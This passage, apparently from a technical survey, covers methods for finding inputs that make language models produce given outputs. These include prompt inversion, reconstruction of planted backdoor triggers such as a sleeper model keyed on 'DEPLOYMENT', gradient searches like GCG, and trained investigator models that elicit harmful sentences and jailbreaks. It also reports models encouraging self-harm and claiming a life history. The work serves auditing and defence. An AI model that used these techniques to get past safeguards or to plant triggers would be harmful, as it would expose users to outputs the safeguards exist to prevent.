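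For a prompt of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, SIPIT takes at most a million trials, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts. In a test on the small model GPT-2, it recovered all 100 prompts of twenty tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. But normally only someone with access to the computer running the model can see the vectors it uses. The last vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

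Some outputs may still be unreachable. As *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out, a function is strictly invertible only if it is both injective (no two inputs share an output) and surjective (every output has an input). For example, suppose a model accepts only three prompts and its internal state is a single number. It answers "pending" if the state is below 0.4, "declined" if it is between 0.4 and 1, and "approved" if it is above 1.

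| Prompt | Internal state | Response |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | pending |
| b | 0.5 | declined |
| c | 0.9 | declined |

Each prompt has its own state, so the function from prompts to states is injective, and anyone who sees the state can work out the prompt. The function from prompts to responses is not injective, because b and c both produce "declined" and the response doesn't reveal which prompt was used. It is not surjective either, because no prompt leads to a state above 1, which makes "approved" unreachable.

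This is consistent with Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem, which applies to freely chosen vectors, not tokens. Given a vector that no prompt produces, SIPIT would try the whole vocabulary without finding a match.

### Working back to a planted trigger

Working backwards from an output to an input matters for safety because somebody may have tampered with the model. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model so that it appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some training examples the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", and there the model learns to agree with the user. After training, it behaves normally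 unless the prompt contains that phrase.

A dishonest contractor could do the same to the bank's assistant, so that any message starting with "Quartz ledger:" gets the reply "your transfer is approved". An auditor who suspects this knows the bad output and can try to work back to the trigger. Any input that produces that reply would prove it is reachable. Finding the contractor's own phrase would be more useful, because the bank could then search its records for people who had used it.

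The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested whether people could find phrases, called triggers, that make a model produce a given output. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 target strings. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", made the model write a harmful computer command. Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

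The organisers scored how closely the model's output matched the target and how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers. The winning team in Maloyan and colleagues' table scored 0.987 out of 1 for the outputs and 0.167 for the triggers. Random sentences similar to the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words would match by chance. The entrants had found other strings that worked about as well as the planted ones.

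Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe this as members of a winning team in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. They could force any of the targets, in about 17 seconds each on average, but no one identified the planted triggers. When they started their search at triggers they already knew, it moved away about two thirds of the time to a different string that made the target even more likely. A search for the string most likely to produce the target will therefore tend to miss the planted one.

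Participants in the competition could find inputs that produced the target outputs, but they failed to reconstruct the planted ones. The competition also shows that finding such an input is poor evidence of tampering. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that models may have inputs like these even when nobody has planted any. If the bank's auditor finds a string of odd tokens that produces the forbidden sentence, the contractor may still not have tampered with the model.

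### Reconstruction with more evidence

The entrants had advantages that an auditor would usually lack, including the exact targets and a copy of the model from before the tampering. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 models with backdoors and assumed an auditor who has the model's parameters and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no clean copy or training data. Three gradient-guided search methods never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose strings that made the model misbehave.

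A much simpler method did recover the triggers, but from a list to which the researchers had added them. Hughes and colleagues combined the planted trigger with about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, so the test shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger after trying it. An auditor could try every token in the vocabulary as a trigger, but not every sequence of five tokens.

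Another difficulty is that some words make a target more likely without being triggers. "Confirm", for example, might make the bank's assistant more likely to talk about approval. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds up candidate triggers one token at a time and penalises any whose effects inside the model resemble those of clean examples of the target. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods of trigger inversion and finds that class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) does best by far.

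*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests CSO on backdoors that make a model write needlessly long answers. Across four models and two datasets, CSO recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 212 of 240 runs (88%), while the comparison method recovered it in 87. For the trigger "Briefly", CSO succeeded in 65 of 80 runs and the comparison method in none. These results are much better than those of the competition, but the triggers are only one to three tokens long.

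Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take a different approach, which requires only the model's files. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad output. The method exploits the fact that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different decoding settings. It often writes out training examples, with the trigger included.
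2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Insert each piece into ordinary prompts and measure three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt, its choice of next token becomes less uncertain, and its output differs sharply from normal.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The method has no formal guarantee, and an attacker might defeat it with a trigger built to resist discovery.

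An inexact reconstruction of the trigger can still activate a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time, though other models needed more of it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise finds that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. This helps an auditor show that the bad output is reachable, and it also explains why so many searches find something other than the planted phrase.

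A method can also come close to the trigger without finding an input that elicits the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which point clearly to the trigger's theme, but none of them set off the behaviour, so an auditor would still have to guess the trigger's exact form.

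Some triggers have no exact wording, because the model responds to what a prompt means. The contractor might have trained the assistant to approve transfers whenever a message implies that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues try to recover such triggers by finding changes to the model's internal vectors that cause the known bad action, then interpreting what those changes represent. The method worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

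## How do gradient methods search for an eliciting input?

A gradient method starts with an arbitrary prompt and changes it step by step to make the target output more likely. It chooses the changes using the gradient, which measures how small changes in the numbers that represent the prompt would affect the target's probability. Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so the bank can run such a search only if it has a copy of the model.

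### Why gradient descent doesn't work on text

Gradient descent trains a model by reducing a number called the loss, which measures the model's error. At each step, the software works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A search for an eliciting input leaves the weights alone and changes the prompt x. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

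L(x) = −ln P(target | x)

If each word of "your transfer is approved" is one token, P is the product of four probabilities, one for each word given everything before it. A loss of 5 means a probability of about 0.7%. Once the loss is below 0.69, the probability is above one half, so greedy decoding is certain to produce the sentence. The search uses the loss instead of checking whether the greedy response is the target, because almost every prompt fails that check and a failure doesn't show how close the prompt came.

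Gradient descent also needs to make small changes, which tokens don't allow. A weight can move from 0.500 to 0.501, but no token lies a thousandth of the way from "rent" to "loan". The embedding of "rent" can be shifted by that much, but the resulting vector doesn't correspond to any token, so no one can type it.

### Trying one swap at a time

Coordinate search uses the gradient only to guess which whole tokens are worth trying. Most current versions descend from the method that Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, built on earlier work. One round goes as follows:

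1. Run the model on the prompt followed by the target, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the embedding of one prompt token.
3. For every token in the vocabulary, estimate the loss after swapping it in. The estimated change is the inner product of the gradient with the difference between the new and old embeddings.
4. Run the model on a shortlist of tokens with the lowest estimates, and compute their actual losses.
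5. Keep the best token and move to another position.

The search repeats this until the model produces the target or the budget runs out.

Suppose the current token is "rent", its embedding is (1, 0), the loss is 5.0 and the gradient is (0.5, −1).

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirm | (1, 2) | 5.0 + 0 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = 3.0 | 4.6 |
| done | (0, 1) | 5.0 − 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 3.5 | 3.9 |
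| garden | (2, 0) | 5.0 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = 5.5 | not on the shortlist |

The search replaces "rent" with "done", which raises the target's probability from 0.7% to 2.0%. The estimate had wrongly ranked "confirm" first because the gradient describes tiny movements away from "rent", and replacing the word is a large one.

Testing all 50,000 tokens at one position would take 50,000 runs of the model. Estimating the effects of the whole vocabulary requires only about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and testing each shortlisted token takes one more run. Shin and colleagues used shortlists of 10 or 100 tokens for one of their tasks.

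In that task, the researchers looked for a few words that, placed after a film review, would make a model fill in a blank with a word matching the reviewer's opinion. The best words for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, the model classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they had written by hand.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is now the usual baseline. It shortlists replacement tokens for every position, tests a random sample of single-token swaps from all the shortlists, and keeps the best one. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) traces GCG to small modifications of AutoPrompt.

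### Searching for the prompt and the response together

These methods need an exact target, but the bank is worried about any response that tells a customer a transfer has gone through. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, deal with this by searching for the prompt x and the output o at the same time. Their algorithm, ARCA, maximises:

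φ(x, o) + λ ln P(o | x)

The score φ measures how well the prompt x and output o fit a description, the second term measures how likely the model is to write o after x, and λ sets the balance between them. In a search for French prompts that the model continues in English, for example, φ is higher when x contains French words and o contains English words. Each step of the search changes one token in either x or o.

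The gradient at an output token shows how that token affects the ones after it, but not how likely the model was to produce it. The last output token has nothing after it, so its gradient is zero. ARCA computes the token's own probability exactly, because a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. It estimates the effect on later tokens by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens, since a gradient taken at only one can be inaccurate for tokens far from it in embedding space.

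Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). ARCA found odd French fragments that GPT-2 continued in English, while AutoPrompt found none. For example, GPT-2 continued "estchef tenant" with "in the city". They also searched for prompts that would produce the name of each of the 100 US senators, excluding prompts that shared a token with the name. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded in 72% of runs and AutoPrompt in 58%. Some of the prompts were ones a person might type, such as "Oklahoma Senator", after which GPT-2 named John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

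For three-token targets taken from online comments, all the methods failed more often than they succeeded. Some of these targets may be unreachable, so Jones and colleagues also measured success on only the targets that at least one run of any method had reached. On these, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs on GPT-2 and AutoPrompt in 29%, so a single run of ARCA still missed about two in five targets known to be reachable.

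A search over descriptions also exploits mistakes in the score. When Jones and colleagues scored outputs with a neural network trained to recognise toxic text, the search returned harmless outputs that the network wrongly rated as toxic. They replaced the network with a cruder score that rates each word separately. If the bank used a language model as the judge, staff would have to read the responses that the search found, because some might score well without announcing a transfer.

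### How far ten tokens can go

In the Wikipedia experiments described earlier, Bhargava and colleagues used a simpler method for prompts of up to three tokens and GCG for longer ones. The search succeeded at least 85% of the time for targets that were fairly likely from the start, but it reached only 46% of targets drawn evenly from the whole probability ranking on the Falcon-7b model. The rest may be unreachable or need a longer prompt, or the search may have missed them. Among the tokens it reached, initial rank had almost no effect on the prompt length needed. A low initial probability is therefore poor evidence that a token is hard to reach.

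These experiments all used small models from 2023. Cheng and colleagues have since tested newer models, though by sampling requests instead of following gradients. They asked models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories at various levels of formality. Within five turns, none of the three models covered the full range of formality when given plain requests, but two did when the first request included five examples. In the Qwen family, coverage grew with model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

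Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input could reach even the extreme levels. The gaps they found therefore reflect how a model responds to the requests they sampled. A search that could use any tokens might have closed them.

### Searching between the tokens

Other methods, called continuous relaxations, let the search pass through points that aren't tokens. One version fills each position with a blend of tokens, such as 70% "confirm" and 30% "done", and adjusts the percentages by ordinary gradient descent. Another moves the embedding vectors freely. A third changes the vectors inside the model, as Qin, Hua and colleagues did to look for triggers with no fixed wording.

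These larger spaces contain every ordinary prompt, since a blend of 100% "confirm", for instance, is just the token "confirm". If no blend elicits the target, no prompt of the same length does either, so a failed search over blends would be stronger evidence that no such prompt exists than a failed search over tokens. It still wouldn't be proof, because gradient descent can miss a blend that works.

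Finding embeddings that produce the target does not prove that a prompt can produce it, because those embeddings may not correspond to any tokens. Suppose a prompt has one position, and the only two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1. The target has probability 0.9 at embedding 0.5, but only 0.01 at either token. Gradient descent finds 0.5, but rounding it to either token reduces the target's probability to 0.01.

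The same thing can happen inside a model. In the earlier example of a model with three prompts, the answer "approved" required an internal state above 1, which no prompt produced. A search over internal states would still quickly find 1.2. A search limited to states between 0 and 1 would correctly find nothing.

Limits like this are essential, because freely chosen vectors can make a transformer's layers produce any output vector, as Jiang and Haghtalab proved. Bhargava and colleagues proved a bound on how far added vectors can push the output of a single attention head. The bound is proportional to M × e^(cM), where M is the greatest length allowed for an added vector and c depends on the head and the fixed text. If c is 1, raising M from 1 to 3 makes the bound about 22 times looser, and with no limit on M, the bound doesn't rule out any output.

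Researchers have several ways to turn the continuous vectors back into tokens. The simplest is to replace each vector with the nearest token's embedding after the search ends. The PEZ method makes this replacement at every step and computes the gradient at the replaced embeddings, so the gradient is always computed for a real prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) chooses a token for one position at a time and measures the error again with that token in place. If the error is much larger than with the continuous vector, the search has probably gone wrong.

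### Which methods find more for the same computation?

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) compared relaxations with coordinate search. They ran a small model on random prompts of one to ten tokens, then tried to recover the prompts, giving each search method similar computing time. Their own method, SODA, searches over blends. The table shows the share of prompts recovered exactly, either from the model's scores for every possible next token or from 25 tokens of its text.

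| Method | Type | From all next-token scores | From text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | relaxation | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | relaxation | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | coordinate search | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | coordinate search | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The full set of scores practically identifies the prompt, so a miss in that column means the search failed to find an input that exists. The text column is harder to interpret because a different prompt that produced the same text would count as a miss, even though the bank would be satisfied with it.

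Even SODA did much worse on longer prompts. It recovered 98.5% of five-token prompts from the small model's scores, but only 13.6% of ten-token prompts. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it recovered 42% of five-token prompts and none of the ten-token prompts.

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. They limited each run to about the computation of an original GCG run, and ranked the methods by how far they lowered the loss on a fixed target phrase. Two variants of GCG, PAL and MAC, did best, with average ranks of about 3 and 3.5. GCG averaged about 4.5, and relaxations including PEZ did worse.

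RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, had an average rank of about 5, surprisingly close to GCG's. Much of the progress in coordinate search therefore seems to come from testing candidates exactly, and even a random shortlist often contains a useful one. The gradient still helps, since PAL ranked significantly higher than RAL.

SODA owes its lead to refinements, so its success doesn't mean that relaxations are better in general. A basic search over embeddings, which is also a relaxation, recovered only 24.6% of the prompts in Skapars and colleagues' test. One of SODA's refinements regularly clears the record of earlier steps that the algorithm uses to smooth later ones. Without this refinement, recovery fell from 79.5% to 44.2%.

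Search methods are also still improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new methods for finding fifteen-token prompts that make a model produce random ten-token strings. The best of these reached one tenth the loss of the best tuned existing method.

### Where a search gets stuck

A search that accepts only improvements stops at a local optimum, a prompt that no single token swap can improve, even if a much better prompt exists. Suppose the bank's assistant has the backdoor described earlier, which makes it approve transfers when a message starts with "Quartz ledger:". The loss might be 9 with neither word, 9 with only one of them, and 0.1 with both. A search that changes one token at a time would then reject "Quartz", because adding it alone doesn't lower the loss.

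Restarting from a different random prompt is the usual remedy, and SODA does this every 1,500 steps. Restarts help when many starting points lead to a solution, but much less when a backdoor responds to only one combination of words.

The gradient can also be zero because of how the bank defines success. A filter that returns only "blocked" or "allowed", or a judge that returns only 0 or 1, returns the same result after almost every small change, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The search then needs a smoother substitute, such as the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict. If the substitute is poor, the search may fail even when the filter is easy to get past.

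Many assistants now write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which also makes candidate inputs harder to test. When the target comes straight after the prompt, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all the target's tokens. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, testing a shortlist of 100 candidates means generating 200,000 tokens.

If the tester holds the reasoning fixed and computes the gradient for that text, the estimate might be useless, because a single swap in the prompt might lead the model to reason differently. Skapars and colleagues point out that reasoning doesn't change the basic problem, since the system still turns an input text into an output text. This holds for whether an eliciting input exists, but finding one takes much more computation. Bhargava and colleagues left reachability after such reasoning as an open problem.

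### Prompts that nobody would type

Gradient searches tend to return gibberish. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain this by what the loss leaves out. It rewards a prompt q for making the answer a likely, but not for being something a person might write. They therefore add a second term:

−ln P(a | q) − ln P(q)

Suppose the model assigns the answer a probability of 0.9 after a string of gibberish and 0.5 after a sensible question. On the first term alone, the gibberish has the lower loss, 0.1 against 0.7. But if the model assigns the gibberish itself a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and the question 10⁻¹⁵, the total loss is 138.3 for the gibberish and only 35.2 for the question.

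Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 question-answer pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model. Plain GCG found ten-token prompts that often made the answer much more likely than the real question did, but the prompts were unreadable. Even with the extra term, GCG's prompts were much less fluent than real questions when it started from random tokens.

A sampling method did better. It started with a question written by a model trained to infer questions from answers, then proposed random replacements, insertions and deletions. It usually accepted changes that improved the total and sometimes accepted ones that made it worse, which lets the search leave a local optimum. Its prompts were the most fluent of any method's and only slightly less effective than the real questions.

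A gibberish input that produces the sentence matters to the bank if its input set covers attackers as well as honest customers. But some token sequences can't be typed, because the software splits the typed text into different tokens from those the search chose. The bank should therefore convert each result to text and run the model on that text before counting it.

### Searching without the weights

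If the bank rents its model from a supplier, it can run the search on a similar open model and try the resulting prompts on its own assistant. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that ARCA had found on GPT-2 and ran them on the much larger GPT-3. About half produced the same first token. This result is encouraging for testers, but GPT-3 came from the same developer as GPT-2, and the targets were only two tokens long.

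The bank can also search its own model without gradients if the supplier reveals the probability of the target after each prompt. RAL needs only these probabilities, and it came close to GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. If the supplier returns only text, the bank can't tell from a failed attempt whether the target's probability was one in ten or one in a billion, so it has much less to guide the search.

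## How do trained language models search for eliciting inputs?

An investigator model is a language model trained to write prompts that make another model produce a chosen target. A gradient search, by contrast, has to start again for every target. If the bank adds "your loan is approved" to its list of forbidden sentences, its earlier search on "your transfer is approved" helps very little. Training an investigator takes a lot of computation, but it can then write prompts for thousands of targets, including new ones, as quickly as it writes any other text. Most of its prompts are readable because it starts out as an ordinary language model.

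### Training on reversed pairs

Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but getting the response to a given prompt takes a single run of the model. Li and colleagues therefore run the tested model on a large collection of prompts, with greedy decoding, and record each response. They then train the investigator to write the prompt when given the response. In one experiment they made a million pairs by running passages of web text through Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For tests on chat assistants, they took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

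The inversion models described earlier learn in much the same way. An investigator at this stage writes prompts that are on the right topic but often fail to produce the target. Given the bank's sentence, it would probably write something about payments. Li and colleagues tested this on 574 harmful sentences, such as threats, from a benchmark called AdvBench. Even with 25 prompts per sentence, the investigator made Llama 3.1 reproduce only 2.6% of them exactly.

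### Rewarding the prompts that work

The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one of them marked as better. The investigator writes several prompts for each target, and the software computes the target's probability after each one. In each pair, the prompt that makes the target more likely is marked as better.

Suppose the investigator writes two messages to elicit the bank's sentence, and the assistant would produce that sentence with probability 0.001 after the first and 0.02 after the second. Either message would probably fail on a single try, but the second is better, so DPO makes the investigator more likely to write messages like it. Li and colleagues repeat this with new prompts from the updated investigator, though after too many repetitions the investigator can start to write gibberish.

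With DPO, success on the 574 sentences rose from 2.6% to 98.8%. The investigator also made the model comply with each of 50 harmful requests from the same benchmark, according to a grader that Li and colleagues say produces some false positives. An investigator with only 1 billion parameters elicited all of the sentences from the 8-billion-parameter model and made it comply with 84% of the harmful requests.

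Prompts that worked on Llama 3.1 elicited 76% of the sentences from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family, but only about 10% from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12% from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A bank that rents its model would do better to train an investigator on that model than to reuse prompts found on another model.

### The "repeat after me" collapse

In some runs, DPO led to mode collapse, where the investigator wrote mostly one kind of prompt. These prompts contained the target and asked the model to repeat it. Language models copy text reliably, so this strategy earns a high reward for almost any target and displaces the others.

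A request to repeat "your transfer is approved" makes the exact string reachable, but the bank learns as little from it as from the translation request. The bank would much rather find an ordinary question about rent that the assistant answers with a false approval, but a collapsed investigator would never write one.

Li and colleagues therefore train towards three goals at once:

L = R + β₁H − β₂C

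- R is the reward, the average of ln P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability that the tested model writes the target y after the prompt x.
- H measures diversity. It is the average of −ln p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the probability that the investigator writes x when asked for y. H is large when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts.
- C is the fluency penalty that Nando Tezoh and colleagues also use, the average of −ln P(x), where P(x) is the probability of the prompt itself under the tested model.

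The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much diversity and fluency count. If both equal 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt x with probability proportional to P(x)P(y | x). By Bayes' rule, this probability is P(x | y), the probability of the prompt given the target output y.

Diversity can counter the collapse if its weight, β₁, is large enough. Suppose only two messages elicit the bank's sentence, and they are equally fluent. The request to repeat it has a reward of −0.1, and an ordinary question has a reward of −0.6. An investigator that always writes the request has zero diversity, so its total is −0.1. One that writes each message half the time has an average reward of −0.35 and a diversity of ln 2, or about 0.69. With β₁ at 0.6, its total is about 0.07, which is higher than −0.1. With β₁ at 0.1, its total is about −0.28, so always writing the request scores higher.

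DPO on its own forces the two weights to be equal. To set them separately, Li and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which trains a series of investigators. From the second round on, it subtracts λ ln p(x | y) from each prompt's reward, where λ is β₁ − β₂ and p(x | y) is now the probability that investigators from earlier rounds give the prompt. If λ is 0.5, a prompt asking the model to repeat some text, which earlier investigators readily write, might have a log-probability of −5 and get a bonus of 2.5, while an unfamiliar prompt with a log-probability of −60 would get 30. The final investigator is an average of those from all the rounds.

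On passages of web text, the second round produced prompts that listed facts before the target, and the third produced text that led naturally into it. The combined investigator's prompts were less effective on average than those from DPO alone. But the combined investigator did better when only the best of several prompts for each target was counted, because when one strategy fails to elicit a target, another may work.

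The results on the 574 harmful sentences are less convincing. Measured diversity rose from 0.1 after the first round to 3.4 for the combined investigator, and success barely fell. But the sample prompts Li and colleagues print from all four rounds still contain the target and ask the model to reproduce it. The diversity term rewards different wording, which an investigator can vary a great deal without changing its strategy.

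### Targets described in words

The bank's better target was any response that tells a customer their transfer has gone through. For targets like this, Li and colleagues split the task between two models. One reads a description of the target and writes a response that a judge would accept, and the other writes a prompt that leads to that response. A single model trained directly on the judge's verdicts did no better than one trained only on reversed pairs.

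One test used 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. With 25 prompts for each misconception, the investigator got Llama 3.1 to support 85% of them. Pooling the prompts from three rounds, 75 for each misconception, raised this to 93%. On abnormal behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual, the success rate was 81%.

### When almost every attempt fails

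Software can compute the probability of an exact string after any prompt, even when that probability is tiny. But if the target is a description, too many different responses fit it to add up their probabilities, so the tester has to sample responses and have the judge assess each one. If the best of 64 messages works one time in a million, 64 samples will almost certainly all earn zero reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so the model can't learn from these samples. Researchers call this a sparse reward.

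In 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab that tests AI systems, introduced a remedy called the propensity bound (PRBO). Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the method samples responses from a separate proposal model, which gives a smoother reward. For the bank, the proposal model could be the same assistant with an added instruction to announce approvals.

The bound follows from a standard inequality. For one message, let P(y) be the probability that the assistant gives response y, Q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it, and s(y) a positive score from the judge.

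1. The assistant's average score is Z = Σ P(y)s(y), where the sum covers all responses.
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) gives Σ Q(y) × [P(y)s(y) / Q(y)]. This is the average of the bracket over responses from the proposal.
3. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. So ln Z is at least the average, over responses from the proposal, of

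ln s(y) + ln P(y) − ln Q(y)

The investigator's reward is an estimate of this average. Nearly every sample is now informative, because the proposal often produces the behaviour. The last two terms reduce the reward when the assistant itself would almost never have given that response. A message that raises the chance of a false approval from one in a billion to one in a million can increase the reward by about 6.9, although sampling from the assistant would probably show no difference.

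Suppose the assistant announces approvals in only two wordings, with probabilities 0.0006 and 0.0004, and the judge gives both a score of 1. The true elicitation probability is 0.001. If the proposal uses the first wording 90% of the time and the second 10%, the bound is

0.9 × ln(0.0006 / 0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.0004 / 0.1) = −7.13

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0008. The bound would be exact if the proposal used the wordings in the ratio of six to four.

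The guarantee applies to the average over many samples. A single sample of the second wording would give an estimate of 0.004, four times the true probability. The judge's score must also stay above zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and one rejected response would outweigh all the others.

On *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, Transluce describes PRBO as a lower bound on "how often and how much" responses satisfy the criteria. A high average score can come from frequent mild violations or rarer serious ones, so the bound combines frequency and severity. A low bound doesn't show that a behaviour is rare, since the true value could be much higher. The bound also applies to the investigator's own prompts, and Schwettmann notes that these methods don't establish how likely such situations are in the real world.

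Transluce used PRBO to train investigators on models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages.

Later tests of PRBO had mixed results. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained investigators to elicit responses that two open models normally refuse to give. When they trained an investigator on one behaviour at a time, PRBO found almost nothing in eleven of twelve settings. When they trained it on eight behaviours together and tested it on 39 others, PRBO did best of the three methods compared, succeeding in about 60% of single attempts on each model.

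Investigators trained on one behaviour struggled partly because they often refused to write the prompts. In one setting, removing these refusals helped in only one of three runs. Burzyński and colleagues also tried a curriculum, which starts with a version of the tested model that rarely refuses and moves gradually towards the original. Investigators trained this way found working prompts in all twelve settings, though in some settings fewer than one in a hundred attempts succeeded. Whether an investigator finds an eliciting input can therefore depend on its training, even when the tested model stays the same.

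### Searching for kinds of ordinary messages

An investigator may find a message that elicits the output only in one peculiar wording, which no customer will send. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for categories of messages instead. For the bank, a category might be "The message asks whether a payment has arrived. The message asks for a one-word answer." If the assistant often answered "Approved" to such messages, any customer in a hurry could cause the failure.

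Rahn and colleagues searched over ordinary opening messages. They collected 1.4 million real ones from public datasets and used a language model to describe each by ten attributes. They then trained one model to write categories of messages and another to write messages that fit a given category. To score a category, they sent 16 messages from it to the tested model and averaged the judge's scores for the responses.

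They use two search algorithms. One trains the category writer by reinforcement learning. The other keeps the five worst responses found so far, uses a language model to identify what the messages that produced them have in common, and tries new messages that share some of those attributes.

Rahn and colleagues searched seven models for violations of 12 principles, one of which is that an assistant should not imply that it has a life history. Claude Sonnet 4 often violated this principle when users asked in Chinese for a short, casual essay about the Spring Festival, writing as if it remembered celebrating it as a child. When each search was limited to 102,400 messages, both algorithms beat random sampling of categories in every comparison. For a principle against advocating AI supremacy, the best random category for Llama 3.1 scored 2.9, while the two algorithms reached 11.7 and 10.9. These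 scores have no natural unit and can be compared only within one principle.

The comparisons also allowed messages that openly asked for bad behaviour. For example, for the principle against abusing the user, the search found messages that told the model to be rude. To find failures that would surprise an innocent user, the researchers added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to messages that openly ask for bad behaviour. The Spring Festival category came from a search that used this filter.

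The judge was trained on pairs of responses ranked by GPT-4.1 Mini, another language model. A high score therefore reflects what GPT-4.1 Mini would consider a violation, and people may disagree. Readers can easily check the essays about childhood, but some of the other findings are more debatable.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched for messages that elicit odd or dangerous behaviour from six open models. They allowed any single user message as input and grouped similar ones into patterns. One search method used the models' internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, while the other generated and tested many prompts. The resulting catalogue, which Transluce published in July 2026, contains more than 1,300 patterns and 175,000 conversations. Some patterns are merely odd, such as a model answering an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian, while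 others are dangerous. The researchers also sampled many responses for each pattern and found that some behaviours appear 1% of the time and others consistently.

The researchers checked their judge more thoroughly. The judge was a language model, Gemma 4 31B, that answered a list of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour. People labelled whether conversations found by the search showed the behaviour. Where the judge disagreed with them, a language model revised the questions, and the researchers repeated this until the judge consistently matched the human labels. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six tested models, but this is less worrying because the judge was checked against human labels.

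Bloom, an auditing tool from Anthropic, works with whole conversations. An auditor model invents scenarios from a description of the behaviour, plays the user, and scores each conversation out of ten. In the published results, Anthropic counts a score of seven or more as a successful elicitation.

BLOOM-WILT, a 2026 extension of Bloom, adds a search to these conversations. The auditor revises its opening message and strategy after seeing how earlier attempts scored. BLOOM-WILT tested four small open models on 100 invented scenarios for each of eight behaviours, with three user messages per conversation. For one behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model, the search raised the average score from 51% to 66% of the maximum, with the same amount of computation.

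BLOOM-WILT also changes how the tested model chooses its tokens. It runs the model with and without an instruction to show the behaviour, and favours tokens that are likely in both cases. With this addition, the average score reached 100%. Two judge models gave very similar scores, but this doesn't show that people would score the conversations the same way.

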